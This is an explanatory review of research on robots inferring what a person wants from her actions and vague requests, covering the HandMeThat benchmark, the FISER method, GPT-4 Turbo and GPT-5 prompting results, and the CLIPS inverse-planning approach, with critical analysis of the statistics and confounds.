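An agent succeeds on HandMeThat when it does what a simulated person has in mind without asking her. Unlike a real person, she plans efficiently and keeps the same goal throughout, which affects the scores. The benchmark also can't show how often real people are this vague, because Wan and colleagues generated her requests using constants chosen to give a good mix of long and short ones.

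She also speaks as if the robot already knew her goal, because the Rational Speech Acts model takes P(m) from her true goal. This is why she gives the full description less than 2 per cent of the time in the kitchen example. If the listener considered the five tasks equally likely, speaker S₁ would give it 25 per cent of the time. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this problem makes some Level 3 episodes unsolvable. A better model would have her consider which goals the robot could infer from her actions, but they found that this required too much computation with so many possible goals.

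Some of her goals are odd. The template for collecting aluminium cans requires every drink of one kind to be in an ashcan, and the list of drinks includes milk, so she may be throwing out all the milk in the house. Common sense can therefore lead an agent to the wrong answer. In the FISER paper, Wan and colleagues describe GPT-4 Turbo fetching a radish for someone who was making soup. Some soups do contain radish, but the answer was wrong because the templates don't connect the two.

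For these reasons, 100 per cent is not a realistic target on Levels 3 and 4, but the human scores of 40 and 30 per cent are not a reliable ceiling. A score of 30 per cent can't come from 25 episodes, so the human test for version 2 must have used a different number of episodes on at least that level. All the human scores are multiples of ten, so the sample could be as small as ten. With four successes in ten, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 17 to 69 per cent. Models that Wan and colleagues trained for FISER later beat the human scores on both levels. Those models were trained on more than 100,000 episodes with the same simulated speaker, so they may have learned that speaker's patterns without becoming better than humans at understanding what people mean.

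The benchmark also doesn't test asking for clarification, one of the three ways to handle an ambiguous request. Its software lets a robot ask questions such as "Which type do you mean?", and the simulated person can answer "I mean the apple" or "Either is fine". Wan and colleagues switched this off because no learning program of the time could ask useful questions. On Level 4, where the robot lacks the information by definition, it has to guess when the sensible thing would be to ask, and a lucky guess counts as a success. All wrong objects also count the same, however much trouble they would cause the person.

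Published success rates for agents allowed 40 actions are not comparable with those for agents allowed a single attempt. Fetching an object usually takes four or five actions, so 40 are enough to try eight or more objects. In version 2, 68 per cent of the test episodes are on Level 2, so an average over all the episodes is a poor measure of performance on Levels 3 and 4.

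## FISER: predicting the person's intention before choosing actions

In HandMeThat's oracle test, a network did better on ambiguous requests when researchers told it the person's goal. Nobody supplies the goal in a real home, so a robot has to infer it. FISER (Follow Instructions with Social and Embodied Reasoning) is a method for doing this. Yanming Wan and colleagues released it in 2024 and published it the following year at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference. They tested it on the HandMeThat benchmark, which Wan had also led the work on.

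Earlier robots that took instructions through a language model mostly faced easier requests. Wan and colleagues give the example of SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model judges which of a robot's skills would help. They say the most ambiguous request it handled was "I spilled my coke, can you bring me something to clean it up?" A sponge was the only cleaning tool around, so the words and the scene were enough to identify what to bring. They would not be enough to identify the object in "pass that from the sofa" if the sofa held a book and a coat.

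FISER makes the network predict the person's intention as a separate step before it chooses actions. Wan and colleagues argue that her actions, her words and the robot's criterion for success all depend on the same hidden goal. In their view, training a network to handle the sofa request by producing commands directly, with the record of her actions as extra input, overlooks this connection. The method assumes that she keeps one goal for the whole episode, works towards it sensibly while the robot watches, and makes a single request.

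### Three functions

FISER divides the problem into plan recognition (PR), task recognition (TR) and grounded planning (GP). Let s be the current state of the home, τ the record of the person's actions, u her words, p the part of her overall goal that she wants help with, and m the requested task.

PR(s, τ, u) → p

TR(s, p, u) → m

GP(s, p, m) → the robot's actions

Plan recognition predicts only one part of the overall goal because many HandMeThat goals have several parts. To clear the table after dinner, for example, the person has to put two kinds of cutlery into separate buckets and also put a seasoning into a bucket. A robot that has seen her move only forks can't tell what the other parts are. The goal of boxing up books has a single part, so in that case p is the overall goal.

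The sofa request goes through the functions like this:

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Plan recognition | The room, the books she has boxed so far, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" | All the books should be in the box |
| Task recognition | The room, the statement about the books, her words | She should be holding book 0 |
| Grounded planning | The room, the statement about the books, the task | Move to the sofa, pick up book 0, move to her, give her book 0 |

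In plan recognition, the robot rules out the coat because it doesn't help get all the books into the box. In task recognition, the robot uses "from the sofa" to rule out books elsewhere in the room. It then has an exact task before it starts planning, so it doesn't have to interpret "that" while choosing actions.

Plan recognition is optional. Without it, task recognition works directly from her actions, as TR(s, τ, u) → m, and the planner receives τ in place of p. Wan and colleagues call this shorter version "FISER" and the full one "FISER+PR". In FISER+PR, if plan recognition wrongly concludes that she is packing coats, task recognition doesn't have the record of her actions to correct the mistake.

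FISER infers intent first, but its network learns from labelled examples to map observations directly to an answer. It doesn't use inverse planning, which would calculate how probable the person's actions are under each goal. Each function passes on only its best answer. In the earlier sofa example, the robot had weak evidence of her goal after one book and strong evidence after three. A robot using FISER would hand over a book in both cases, because the planner doesn't receive the probability and the robot can't ask.

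### A small network with labels in the middle

Wan and colleagues built the functions into a Transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. Theirs has about 5 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while large language models usually have billions. They trained it from scratch because HandMeThat's descriptions were too long for existing small language models.

The network has four inputs: the home, the person's actions, her request, and the results of the robot's own actions so far. It represents each object in the home as one vector that combines the object's type, attributes and location. The same vector replaces the object's name in the record of her actions, so an action involving "book 1" also includes, for example, that the book is red and in the box. Each input has its own stream, and a small connecting network lets the streams exchange information after every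 layer.

The network has nine layers. When it uses all three functions, it predicts p after the third layer, m after the sixth and the robot's next action after the ninth. Once predicted, p replaces the record of her actions as input to the later layers, and m replaces her words. The replacement is incomplete when the same network makes both predictions, because the streams have already exchanged some information by then.

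The label for p consists of four words: a quantifier, a subject, a verb and an object. Having all the books in the box becomes "for-all, book, inside, box". To score a combination, the network uses the approximation

log P(Q, S, V, O) ≈ log P(Q) + log P(V) + log P(S | Q, V) + log P(O | Q, V)

Once the quantifier and the verb are fixed, the network chooses the subject and the object separately, which can produce a goal that nobody would have. As an invented example, suppose the evidence gives a probability of 0.4 to "all books inside a box", 0.3 to "all drinks inside an ashcan" and 0.3 to "all notebooks inside an ashcan". "Book" is the most likely subject and "ashcan" the most likely object, so the network would predict that the person wants to throw away all her books. Wan and colleagues don't report how often such mixtures occur.

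The label for m is more specific because it names book 0, not just "book". To choose the next action, the network scores every combination of an action type and one or two objects, such as "put book 0 into box 1", and picks the highest-scoring one that the current state allows. It then receives a description of the result and chooses again.

HandMeThat's simulated episodes already include these labels. For recordings from real homes, someone would have to work out and write down what each person wanted.

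### Training the parts together or separately

Wan and colleagues trained the network in two ways. In end-to-end training, all nine layers learn together, mainly to copy an expert's actions, with an added penalty for wrong intermediate predictions. In multi-staged training, one network learns to recognise the requested task and another learns to plan. The planner receives the true task during training and the first network's prediction during testing.

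Training the planner took about eight hours per pass through the data on a single graphics card, roughly a week in all. The recognition network took under an hour per pass. Together the two staged networks have 4.7 million parameters, slightly fewer than the end-to-end network's 5.1 million, so their better results are not due to size.

The test used version 2 of HandMeThat in the fully observable setting, and the robot could try only one object. Wan and colleagues trained every network three times from different random starting points. These are the average success rates:

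| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 77.7% | 55.3% | 36.3% | 38.3% |
| FISER, multi-staged | 89.0% | 74.0% | 52.3% | 42.7% |
| FISER+PR, multi-staged | 72.0% | 74.0% | 52.3% | 51.0% |
| FISER, end-to-end | 74.3% | 73.7% | 47.3% | 41.3% |
| FISER+PR, end-to-end | 61.0% | 66.7% | 47.0% | 42.0% |

Multi-staged FISER averaged 64.5 per cent across the four levels, compared with 51.9 per cent for the plain Transformer, which received the same information about each episode.

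Wan and colleagues suggest that end-to-end training did worse because planning and interpreting people need different internal representations, so learning one interferes with learning the other. The intermediate predictions only partly support this explanation. On Level 1, end-to-end FISER identified the right object 87.8 per cent of the time and multi-staged FISER 93.4 per cent, a gap of less than 6 points, but their success rates differed by almost 15 points. Much of the loss therefore seems to arise after the network identifies the object. The separate planner may have learned better just because it was always given the correct task during training.

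The accuracy figures should be read with caution because they are much higher than the success rates on ambiguous requests. On Level 4, multi-staged FISER identified the right object 68.1 per cent of the time but succeeded only 42.7 per cent of the time. Planning errors alone probably don't explain the gap, because planning from an exact task should be about equally hard on every level. The gap may arise because accuracy is measured over every step of the expert's demonstration, including steps after the expert has picked up the object and the answer is obvious. If so, accuracy overstates how well the network interprets a new request.

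### When stating the goal made things worse

Adding plan recognition to multi-staged FISER lowered success on Level 1 from 89.0 to 72.0 per cent, below the plain Transformer's rate. On this level, the person's words already identify the object. Wan and colleagues think predicting her goal used up capacity the network needed for choosing actions.

Wrong predictions probably contributed too. On Level 1, plan recognition got the four-word goal right in 74.4 per cent of cases, and the accuracy of task recognition fell from 93.4 to 82.4 per cent when it relied on that prediction. If the person asks for the knife in the sink and the network wrongly predicts that she is boxing up books, the extra step can make it less likely to interpret a clear request correctly. Errors can't be the whole explanation, though, because supplying the true overall goal also lowered success on Level 1 in HandMeThat's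 own oracle test.

On Level 1, end-to-end FISER without plan recognition scored 74.3 per cent, below the plain Transformer's 77.7 per cent. The gap is about twice its standard error, but it could be chance because each model had only three training runs. With plan recognition, end-to-end FISER scored 61.0 per cent, a loss too large to dismiss as chance.

Plan recognition raised multi-staged FISER from 42.7 to 51.0 per cent on Level 4, even though the available information cannot settle the requests on that level. Wan and colleagues attribute the gain to a stronger prior, meaning that the network learned what the simulated person tends to want. A robot can also succeed on this level by luck. For example, if the refrigerator holds four pieces of fruit and the person would accept either of the two apples among them, a robot that picks a piece at random succeeds half the time.

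An agent could avoid some of these losses by first checking whether the request's wording identifies a single object, and inferring a goal only if it doesn't. HandMeThat's level labels depend on the hidden task, so the agent would have to judge this itself.

### The step or the labels?

Wan and colleagues conclude that explicitly modeling intentions works better than predicting actions directly. However, their comparison changes two things at once, because FISER has an extra step and is also trained with extra labels.

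The label for the requested task mainly provides the answer earlier than the expert's actions do. The plain Transformer's training data already include the answer, because it learns from an expert who picks up the right object. But the expert's first action is to walk to the sofa, which is the right move for both the book and the coat, while the label already names book 0.

The goal label contains new information, since none of the expert's four actions show that the person wants all the books in the box. But adding the label improved multi-staged FISER only on Level 4. FISER made its large gains on Levels 2 and 3 without the label, so extra information about the person's goal is a poor explanation for those gains.

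Earlier and more direct feedback remains a plausible explanation. To test it, researchers could train a plain Transformer to name the requested object as a side task, without passing the answer to the layers that choose actions. If that network matched FISER, the improvement would come from the training label rather than from predicting the intention first. Wan and colleagues did not include such a network in their comparison.

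Multi-staged FISER beat the plain Transformer by 11.3 points on Level 1, where requests are unambiguous and better inference about intentions should hardly matter. Some of its gains of 18.7 points on Level 2 and 16.0 on Level 3 may therefore also come from better planning. End-to-end FISER gained nothing on Level 1 but 18.4 points on Level 2 and 11.0 on Level 3. These results are easier to interpret, and they fit the claim that naming the task helps with ambiguity. On Level 4 it gained only 3.0 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

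Part of FISER's improvement over the plain Transformer could come from fetching more of whatever the person has been handling. HandMeThat's hand-written agent follows this rule, and it did better than the plain Transformer on Levels 2 and 3. Multi-staged FISER beat the hand-written agent by 10 and 13 points on those levels, so it has learned more than this rule.

### Prompting GPT-4 Turbo

Wan and colleagues also tried the idea on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. They changed only its prompt and didn't train it on HandMeThat. The plain prompt described the home, the person's actions and her request, and asked for a list of robot actions.

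A second prompt, called "prompt engineering", added a reminder to open closed containers, a list of the 25 kinds of goal in version 2, and a worked example. In it, someone takes a document from the cabinet, puts it in a box on the sofa and says, "Please give me the dusty one." More than 20 objects in that home are dusty, but only one of them is a document.

The FISER prompt kept all this and added an instruction to think step by step, first naming the object the person was asking for and then listing the actions. The last prompt also opened with a question about what the person was doing, which the model answered by choosing a goal from the list.

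These 2024 results are for a model that newer ones have long overtaken. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues later used FISER prompts with GPT-5.

| GPT-4 Turbo | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 72% | 16% | 5% | 9% |
| Prompt engineering | 82% | 25% | 13% | 9% |
| FISER prompt | 80% | 36% | 18% | 17% |
| FISER+PR prompt | 77% | 34% | 17% | 20% |

All 16 figures are whole percentages, which suggests that Wan and colleagues used 100 episodes per level, as they did for their analysis of failures. On Level 2, then, the FISER prompt raised the number of successes from 25 to 36. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

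√(0.25 × 0.75 / 100 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 100) ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 11-point rise goes from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 24, and a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time. The rise on Level 2 is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

If both prompts were tested on the same 100 episodes, comparing the results episode by episode could give a firmer answer. Suppose the agent solved 18 episodes only with the FISER prompt and 7 only with the other. If the prompts were equally effective, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 4 per cent. If the results differed on many more episodes, the same 11-point rise would be weaker evidence.

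Across the three ambiguous levels combined, the FISER prompt succeeded in 71 of 300 episodes and prompt engineering in 47, a difference of 8 percentage points with a 95 per cent interval from about 2 to 14. The FISER+PR prompt, which also asks about the person's overall goal, succeeded in 71 too, so the extra question made no difference to the total. Wan and colleagues attribute this to language models being poor at building one prediction on another. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 Turbo already considered her goal when it explained which object she wanted. The worked answer that came with the FISER prompt starts by reasoning from the fact that she had put a document in the box.

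Even the combined result doesn't show how much inferring an intention helps by itself, because the FISER prompt was also the first to tell GPT-4 Turbo to think step by step, which can improve answers on many kinds of problem. A prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking but not for the person's intention would have separated the two effects.

Multi-staged FISER averaged 64.5 per cent, about 1.7 times the 37.8 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo with the FISER prompt. Wan and colleagues conclude that general knowledge and careful prompting are not enough for this kind of task. However, their small networks were trained extensively with the simulated speaker, while GPT-4 Turbo was given only a list of the speaker's possible goals and a worked example, so the comparison is weak evidence about the limits of language models.

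### How the two kinds of model failed

Wan and colleagues examined 100 Level 2 episodes for GPT-4 Turbo with the FISER prompt and for their trained FISER network. They sorted the failures into three types, and an episode could fall under more than one.

In a planning failure, the robot looks for an object in the wrong place, leaves out a step or tries something impossible. Redundant behaviour means giving the person something that is already where it belongs, or that she has just handled. For example, the robot takes out a book she has put in the box and hands it back to her. Incorrect intention means fetching something she didn't want, as GPT-4 Turbo did when it fetched a radish for the soup maker.

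GPT-4 Turbo failed in 64 of the 100 episodes. Planning failures made up 36 per cent of these (about 23 episodes), incorrect intentions 31 per cent (about 20) and redundant behaviour 23 per cent (about 15). The planning count fits the model's 80 per cent success rate on Level 1, where planning is the only difficulty.

Turning every planning failure into a success would have raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on Level 2 to at most 59 per cent, still below the trained network's 74 per cent. The trained network largely avoided planning failures and redundant behaviour, and most of its remaining errors came from choosing the wrong object.

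Redundant behaviour is perhaps the most informative of the three. A robot that hands back a book from the box has identified that books matter to the person but has lost track of what she is trying to do with them. Even a robot that states her goal correctly can make this mistake unless it also checks which parts she has already achieved.

### Removing the irrelevant objects

Wan and colleagues tested whether the large number of objects in a HandMeThat home was hurting GPT-4 Turbo's performance. They used the person's true goal to identify irrelevant objects and removed different proportions of them from the description.

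When only relevant objects were left in the scene, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded less than 85 per cent of the time, and its success rate dropped sharply as irrelevant objects were added back. Wan and colleagues infer that language models have trouble picking out the relevant parts of a scene, and that GPT-4 Turbo made many planning errors even without distractions.

The second conclusion is safer, because removing irrelevant objects removes wrong answers as well as shortening the description. If the sofa holds a book and a coat and the researchers delete the coat, a robot can get "pass that from the sofa" right without knowing what the person is doing. The filter therefore gives the model oracle information, and the drop could come from a long description, poor goal inference or both. Telling the model the person's true goal while leaving all the objects in place would show how much of the difficulty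 remains when it doesn't have to infer the goal.

### Comparison with a logic-guided method

Before FISER, the best published results on HandMeThat came from a method that infers goals with logical rules. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration Through Logic-Guided Reasoning*, illustrate it with someone who walks slowly into the bedroom, switches on the television and sits on the sofa. A rule connects these actions with the goal of watching television. The probability of a goal g depends on all the rules that point to it:

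P(g | a, s, τ) ∝ exp(Σ α_f φ_f(g | a, s, τ))

Here, a is the person's latest action, φ_f is how strongly rule f supports the goal in the current situation, and α_f is the learned weight of that rule. One network generates rules from the observed actions. According to Cao and colleagues' supplement, training favours rules that support the correct goal more strongly than the alternatives. The robot then adopts the most probable goal, chooses actions that serve it, and repeats the inference as the person continues.

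This is also an intent-first method, and its results on version 1 of HandMeThat show the pattern one would expect if goal inference helps with ambiguity. Compared with Seq2Seq, the network that learned from expert demonstrations, it gained only 2 points on Level 1 but between 14 and 17 points on the other levels:

| HandMeThat version 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
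| Seq2Seq | 25.5% | 10.4% | 3.95% | 5.3% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 27.7% | 24.8% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Multi-staged FISER, on selected episodes | 89.7% | 63.0% | 28.3% | 40.7% |

Cao and colleagues allowed up to 40 steps, enough to try several objects. But successful episodes averaged only about four moves, so repeated attempts can account for few of the successes.

FISER was tested under different conditions from the earlier method, so its much higher figures don't show that it infers goals better. Wan and colleagues tested FISER only on "bring me" requests whose goals also appear in version 2, and gave it a full view of the home. Cao and colleagues reported results for the partially observable setting, although Wan and colleagues say the earlier system had access to every object at least during training. The two groups also used different sets of goals, and the earlier method's code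 for HandMeThat was not available for a direct comparison.

FISER's biggest lead, 62 points, is on Level 1, where there is no ambiguity, so most of that lead must come from finding and delivering objects more reliably. On Level 3 the lead shrinks to about 7 points. FISER succeeded about a third as often on Level 3 as on Level 1, while the logic-guided method succeeded about three-quarters as often. Perhaps the rules worked well for inferring goals but the robot was poor at acting on them, or perhaps a smaller set of goals made inference easier.

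The comparison also suggests that FISER's learning transfers unevenly. It did equally well on Level 1 episodes from both versions, but on Level 3 it scored 52.3 per cent on version 2 and 28.3 per cent on version 1, although the goals were of the same kinds. FISER seems to have relied on version 2's cut-off rule, which ties the person's request more closely to her earlier actions. This is a concern for real homes, where people ask for help whenever they like.

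Wan and colleagues criticise the logic-guided method for needing structures that researchers design by hand. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to define the properties and relations the rules can mention, and that the quality of the rules depends mainly on that choice. But FISER has a similar restriction. Its plan recognition chooses from a fixed vocabulary, its training covers 25 kinds of goal, and the engineered prompts listed the same 25 for GPT-4 Turbo. If someone collected books to raise a projector to the right height, FISER would have no label for that goal. Plan recognition would have to describe it as something else, such as putting all the books on the table, and the robot would keep bringing books after the projector was high enough.

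## GPT-5 and smaller models on HandMeThat

Wan and colleagues used FISER prompts with only one large language model, GPT-4 Turbo. In October 2026, Hosseynzadeh and colleagues published results for FISER-style prompts on GPT-5, its smaller versions GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, and the small open model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has since replaced it several times. There appear to be no published HandMeThat results for any model released in 2026, so it is unclear how well current models would do.

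### The test and the rival method

Hosseynzadeh and colleagues used version 2 of HandMeThat. They chose four episodes for each combination of its 25 kinds of goal and four levels, for a total of 400, or 100 per level. Each model ran every episode three times with each method. Each run allowed one attempt of at most seven steps, which left little room to try a second object.

Every prompt included two solved episodes as examples, drawn at random from the other 399. An attempt counted as a success if the model identified the exact object the benchmark records as the target.

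The aim was to compare FISER with a new method, CEMIR (Context-Enriched Multimodal Intent Recognition). CEMIR gives the model more material to interpret instead of guiding it through FISER's reasoning steps. For each action the person takes, the language model Qwen3-8B writes a literal description of the scene, and an image generator turns it into a picture. If the person puts a book into a box, the tested model receives the original line of text, a fuller description and an image of the event.

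The inspiration came from the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who argued that stories are central to human intelligence and that people get much of their common sense by perceiving real and imagined events.

Two annotators checked the descriptions and images for 498 actions from 40 episodes and passed 94 per cent of them. In most of the errors, an object's location or state appeared at the wrong point in the sequence. Inaccurate pictures are therefore unlikely to explain CEMIR's results.

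### No measurable difference between the methods

Each cell gives the success rate with FISER first and with CEMIR second:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.3% / 83.0% | 18.0% / 18.3% | 8.0% / 7.0% | 7.3% / 8.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 77.3% / 77.0% | 15.0% / 16.0% | 8.4% / 5.4% | 8.3% / 6.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 63.3% / 58.3% | 7.3% / 8.0% | 4.3% / 5.7% | 4.3% / 5.0% |
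| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 21.7% / 20.0% | 6.0% / 10.3% | 4.0% / 3.7% | 3.7% / 4.3% |

None of the 16 differences is statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The closest is GPT-5-mini's 3-point advantage with FISER on Level 3, which has a p-value of 0.044 before the correction and 0.71 after it. Among 16 independent comparisons, there is about an even chance that at least one would have a p-value as low as 0.044 by luck.

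With GPT-5, CEMIR scored 0.4 points higher averaged over all levels, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.25 points lower to 2.25 higher. The difference is not significant, and the interval suggests that any real difference is small. The results for single levels are less precise, so a non-significant result there could hide a larger difference. For Qwen on Level 2, the interval runs from 0.7 points lower to 10 points higher.

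Hosseynzadeh and colleagues also tested the descriptions and the images separately on Qwen. Images alone raised its Level 2 success rate from 6.0 to 13.3 per cent, but this gain, too, was not significant after correction. On Levels 1 and 3, images alone lowered the score.

CEMIR's small effect is unsurprising because HandMeThat's text already lists every object and its properties. CEMIR makes its descriptions and pictures from that text, so they contain no new facts about the home. Each also covers only one action, and a picture of one book going into a box doesn't make it any clearer that the person wants all the books there. The 40 checked episodes averaged about 12 actions, so CEMIR needed roughly 12 descriptions and 12 images per episode for no measurable gain.

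The choice of model mattered much more, but mainly when the request was clear. With FISER prompts, GPT-5 beat Qwen by 60 points on Level 1, 12 points on Level 2 and about 4 points on Levels 3 and 4. GPT-5 scored 18 per cent on Level 2, far below the 64 per cent scored by HandMeThat's hand-written program, which fetches more of whatever the person has been handling.

### What the comparison leaves out

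The study can't show whether inferring the person's intention first helps GPT-5, because it has no condition in which GPT-5 received the same episodes and examples but was prompted only for actions. CEMIR comes closest to that condition because it drops FISER's separate reasoning steps, but it also adds descriptions and images. The tie could mean that both methods help equally or that neither helps.

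Hosseynzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that separating these effects would require varying the reasoning steps and the added material independently. They still cite the original FISER results as evidence that structured reasoning closes most of the gap on this benchmark, but those results came from other models and also didn't isolate the effect of inferring intentions.

GPT-5 reasons before it answers by default, so it may infer the person's goal even with a plain prompt. The missing comparison would therefore measure the benefit of telling GPT-5 to infer the goal, which could be smaller than the benefit of inferring it.

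*TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a different household test that does include a direct condition. The robot gets a full description of a home and a request that leaves much unsaid. In the main example, a grandmother mentions that rain is coming into her office and that her grandson will call soon, then asks the robot to get her cup and a small table ready there. The robot should close the window, clean the table and the cup, and only then put the cup on the table.

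In the direct condition, a model turns the description and the request directly into a list of actions. With TaskGround, it first picks out the relevant objects and rooms, then lists the conditions the grandmother wants, in order. Fixed household rules add steps the model left out, such as closing a dishwasher before starting it, and a program converts the list into actions.

TaskGround raised success rates across all the model families that Li and colleagues tested. It made Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, competitive with GPT-5 used directly. But TaskGround also removes clutter from the description and takes over the detailed planning, so only part of the gain can come from working out what the person wants. Li and colleagues report that each component contributed to the result, which is some evidence that the inference step helps. In this test, the robot doesn't see the person's earlier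 actions, so it has to infer intentions from words and surroundings.

### Why GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo

With FISER prompts, GPT-5 succeeded on 18 per cent of Level 2 episodes, half the 36 per cent that GPT-4 Turbo achieved two years earlier. The two did about equally well on Level 1. The 18-point gap on Level 2 is too large to be chance, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 6 to 30 points. But GPT-5 may not be worse at understanding people, because the two tests differed in several ways that could explain the gap.

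One difference is that GPT-4 Turbo's single example came with an explanation of the answer, while GPT-5 received two random episodes. For a Level 2 request, GPT-5 had a 44 per cent chance of receiving at least one example from Level 4, where even a perfect reasoner can't work out the answer. There was only a 7 per cent chance that either example involved the same kind of goal as the request. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues describe the FISER examples as "textual trajectories", so it is unclear whether they included any explanation.

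GPT-5 may also have had fewer hints than GPT-4 Turbo, whose fuller prompt included the list of 25 goals. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues say they followed the original prompting protocol, but they don't print their prompts, and they mention only the home, the person's actions and the request when describing the input. GPT-5's scores on the three ambiguous levels (18, 8 and 7 per cent) are close to those of GPT-4 Turbo with its plain prompt (16, 5 and 9 per cent), which had neither the list of goals nor an example. This could be because GPT-5 didn't receive the list either, or it could be a coincidence.

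The scoring may have been stricter for GPT-5. HandMeThat's simulator accepts any object that satisfies the requested task, so if the person wants a book from the sofa and either of two would do, both count. Under a rule that accepts only one exact object, a model that understood such requests perfectly would fail half of them. But identifying an object may be easier than delivering it, so the rule could also have helped GPT-5 in some episodes. It is not clear how Wan and colleagues scored GPT-4 Turbo's lists of actions. The published code, on GitHub's *FISER* page, covers only the small networks they trained themselves, which it tests in the simulator.

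Hosseynzadeh and colleagues also gave every kind of goal equal weight, whereas many Level 2 episodes in the full dataset have simple goals. If GPT-4 Turbo's episodes followed the full dataset's mix, its test was probably easier than theirs.

The two evaluations differ in too many ways for their scores to show which model is better at inferring intentions. A direct comparison would require running both models on the same episodes with the same prompt and scoring.

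### Weak inference or unusual goals?

GPT-5's low scores on ambiguous requests may mean that it is poor at inferring goals from a person's actions. They may also mean that HandMeThat's hidden goals differ from what people ordinarily want. In that case, GPT-5 could be using the actions sensibly as evidence but starting from a prior that doesn't fit the benchmark.

Some goals in HandMeThat are strange. "Loading the dishwasher" means putting tableware in the sink, and "putting away Halloween decorations" includes putting every vegetable of one kind in the cabinet, presumably because the original activity involved pumpkins. But the program can choose any vegetable, such as broccoli. A robot that sees someone put broccoli in a cabinet could reasonably conclude that she is storing groceries and bring her the carrots, although her goal requires more broccoli.

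I doubt that strange goals are the whole explanation. HandMeThat's hand-written program doesn't know the 25 goals either, and it would bring more broccoli. It scores 64 per cent on Level 2, so the person's earlier actions often identify the right object, however odd her reasons. Even allowing for the program's built-in advantages and a different mix of episodes, a model that gave enough weight to what the person had been handling should have done better than 18 per cent.

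The human players' score of 80 per cent on Level 2 is less helpful for deciding between the explanations, because Wan and colleagues introduced the players to the possible tasks before they started. Their success therefore doesn't show that the goals would seem natural to someone who hadn't seen them.

There is also evidence that models are weak at inferring goals even when they are given the possible goals. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave models a list of candidate goals and some of the actions in a plan, then asked how likely each goal was. The problems involved stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages by truck and handling cargo at a dock. An answer counted as correct if it ranked the true goal first or tied for first.

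Gusmão and colleagues compared the models with a program that uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. The program calculates what share of each goal's landmarks has already occurred and picks the goal with the highest share.

| Share of the plan's actions shown | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-20B | Landmark program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 67% | 45% |
| 30% | 37% | 69% | 59% |
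| 50% | 45% | 77% | 69% |
| 70% | 55% | 86% | 87% |
| 100% | 79% | 97% | 99% |

GPT-5.4, a later model than GPT-5, was wrong about a fifth of the time even after seeing the complete plan. It scored 47 per cent with the least evidence, but this overstates its accuracy because it named an average of 4.6 goals as tied for most likely. The true goal was always on the list of candidates, so hidden goals can't explain these errors.

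But GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model from the same company, nearly matched the landmark program when shown the whole plan. Poor use of evidence is therefore not a general limit of language models. The prompt also required each model to give its scores before its explanation, which may have hurt GPT-5.4 if it did little reasoning beforehand. The tests used formal planning problems, so they offer only indirect evidence about how GPT-5 performs in a simulated home.

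A more direct test would be to run GPT-5 on HandMeThat with and without the list of 25 goals. If unfamiliar goals are the main problem, the list should raise its Level 2 score considerably. If the list makes little difference but GPT-5 improves when told the person's true goal, weak inference is the better explanation. If even the true goal doesn't help, the cause must be something else, such as difficulty interpreting the wording or the rule that only one exact object counts.

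Researchers could also give the same episodes to people who have not seen the list. If these people chose the same wrong objects as GPT-5, that would suggest the benchmark's goals conflict with common sense.

Hosseynzadeh and colleagues could first compare GPT-5's scores across goals in their existing runs, which include 12 ambiguous episodes for each kind of goal. If GPT-5 did well when people were boxing up books and badly when they were putting broccoli away for Halloween, unusual goals would probably explain its failures. Similar scores for ordinary and unusual goals would point to weak inference, or to a problem with the prompts or scoring that affected every goal.

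## CLIPS: weighing several possible goals instead of settling on one

CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search) keeps a probability for every goal on a list and picks the action that does best on average across them. FISER, by contrast, passes only its best guess about the person's intention to the part of the network that chooses actions. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) tested CLIPS on simulated household chores and on the grid game of coloured keys, doors and gems in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*.

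CLIPS is a form of inverse planning that treats the person's words as part of her behaviour and assumes her plan includes the robot.

### A plan for two

Someone who says "Could you get the forks and knives?" has already divided up the work in her head. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore model her as making a joint plan, which covers what both she and the robot should do. The model has four steps:

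1. She has a goal, g, from a fixed list. Before seeing any evidence, CLIPS treats every goal on the list as equally likely.
2. She works out a joint plan, π, for reaching g at low cost.
3. She carries out her own part of the plan and expects the robot to do the rest.
4. From time to time she voices some of the plan. The program looks a few steps ahead, keeps the actions worth mentioning, such as picking up an object, and combines a random few of them into a command. A language model links the command to ordinary words.

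She doesn't follow the plan perfectly. If s is the current state of the home, the probability of her action aʰ and the robot's action aʳ under the plan is

π(aʰ, aʳ | s) ∝ exp(−βQ(s, aʰ, aʳ))

Here Q is the estimated cost of reaching the goal after those actions, and β measures how efficient she is. An action that raises Q by one unit is 37 per cent as likely as the best action when β is 1, and 5 per cent as likely when β is 3. CLIPS uses 33 values of β, from 1/8 to 32, so it can give less weight to the movements of someone who seems to be wandering.

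The language model calculates the probability of the person's words given a particular command, but it never chooses what the robot does. It receives the command in formal notation, such as one for handing over a blue key, along with 12 or 18 examples of how people phrase such commands. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly used older models without the usual training to follow instructions, because that training can make a model's probabilities overconfident.

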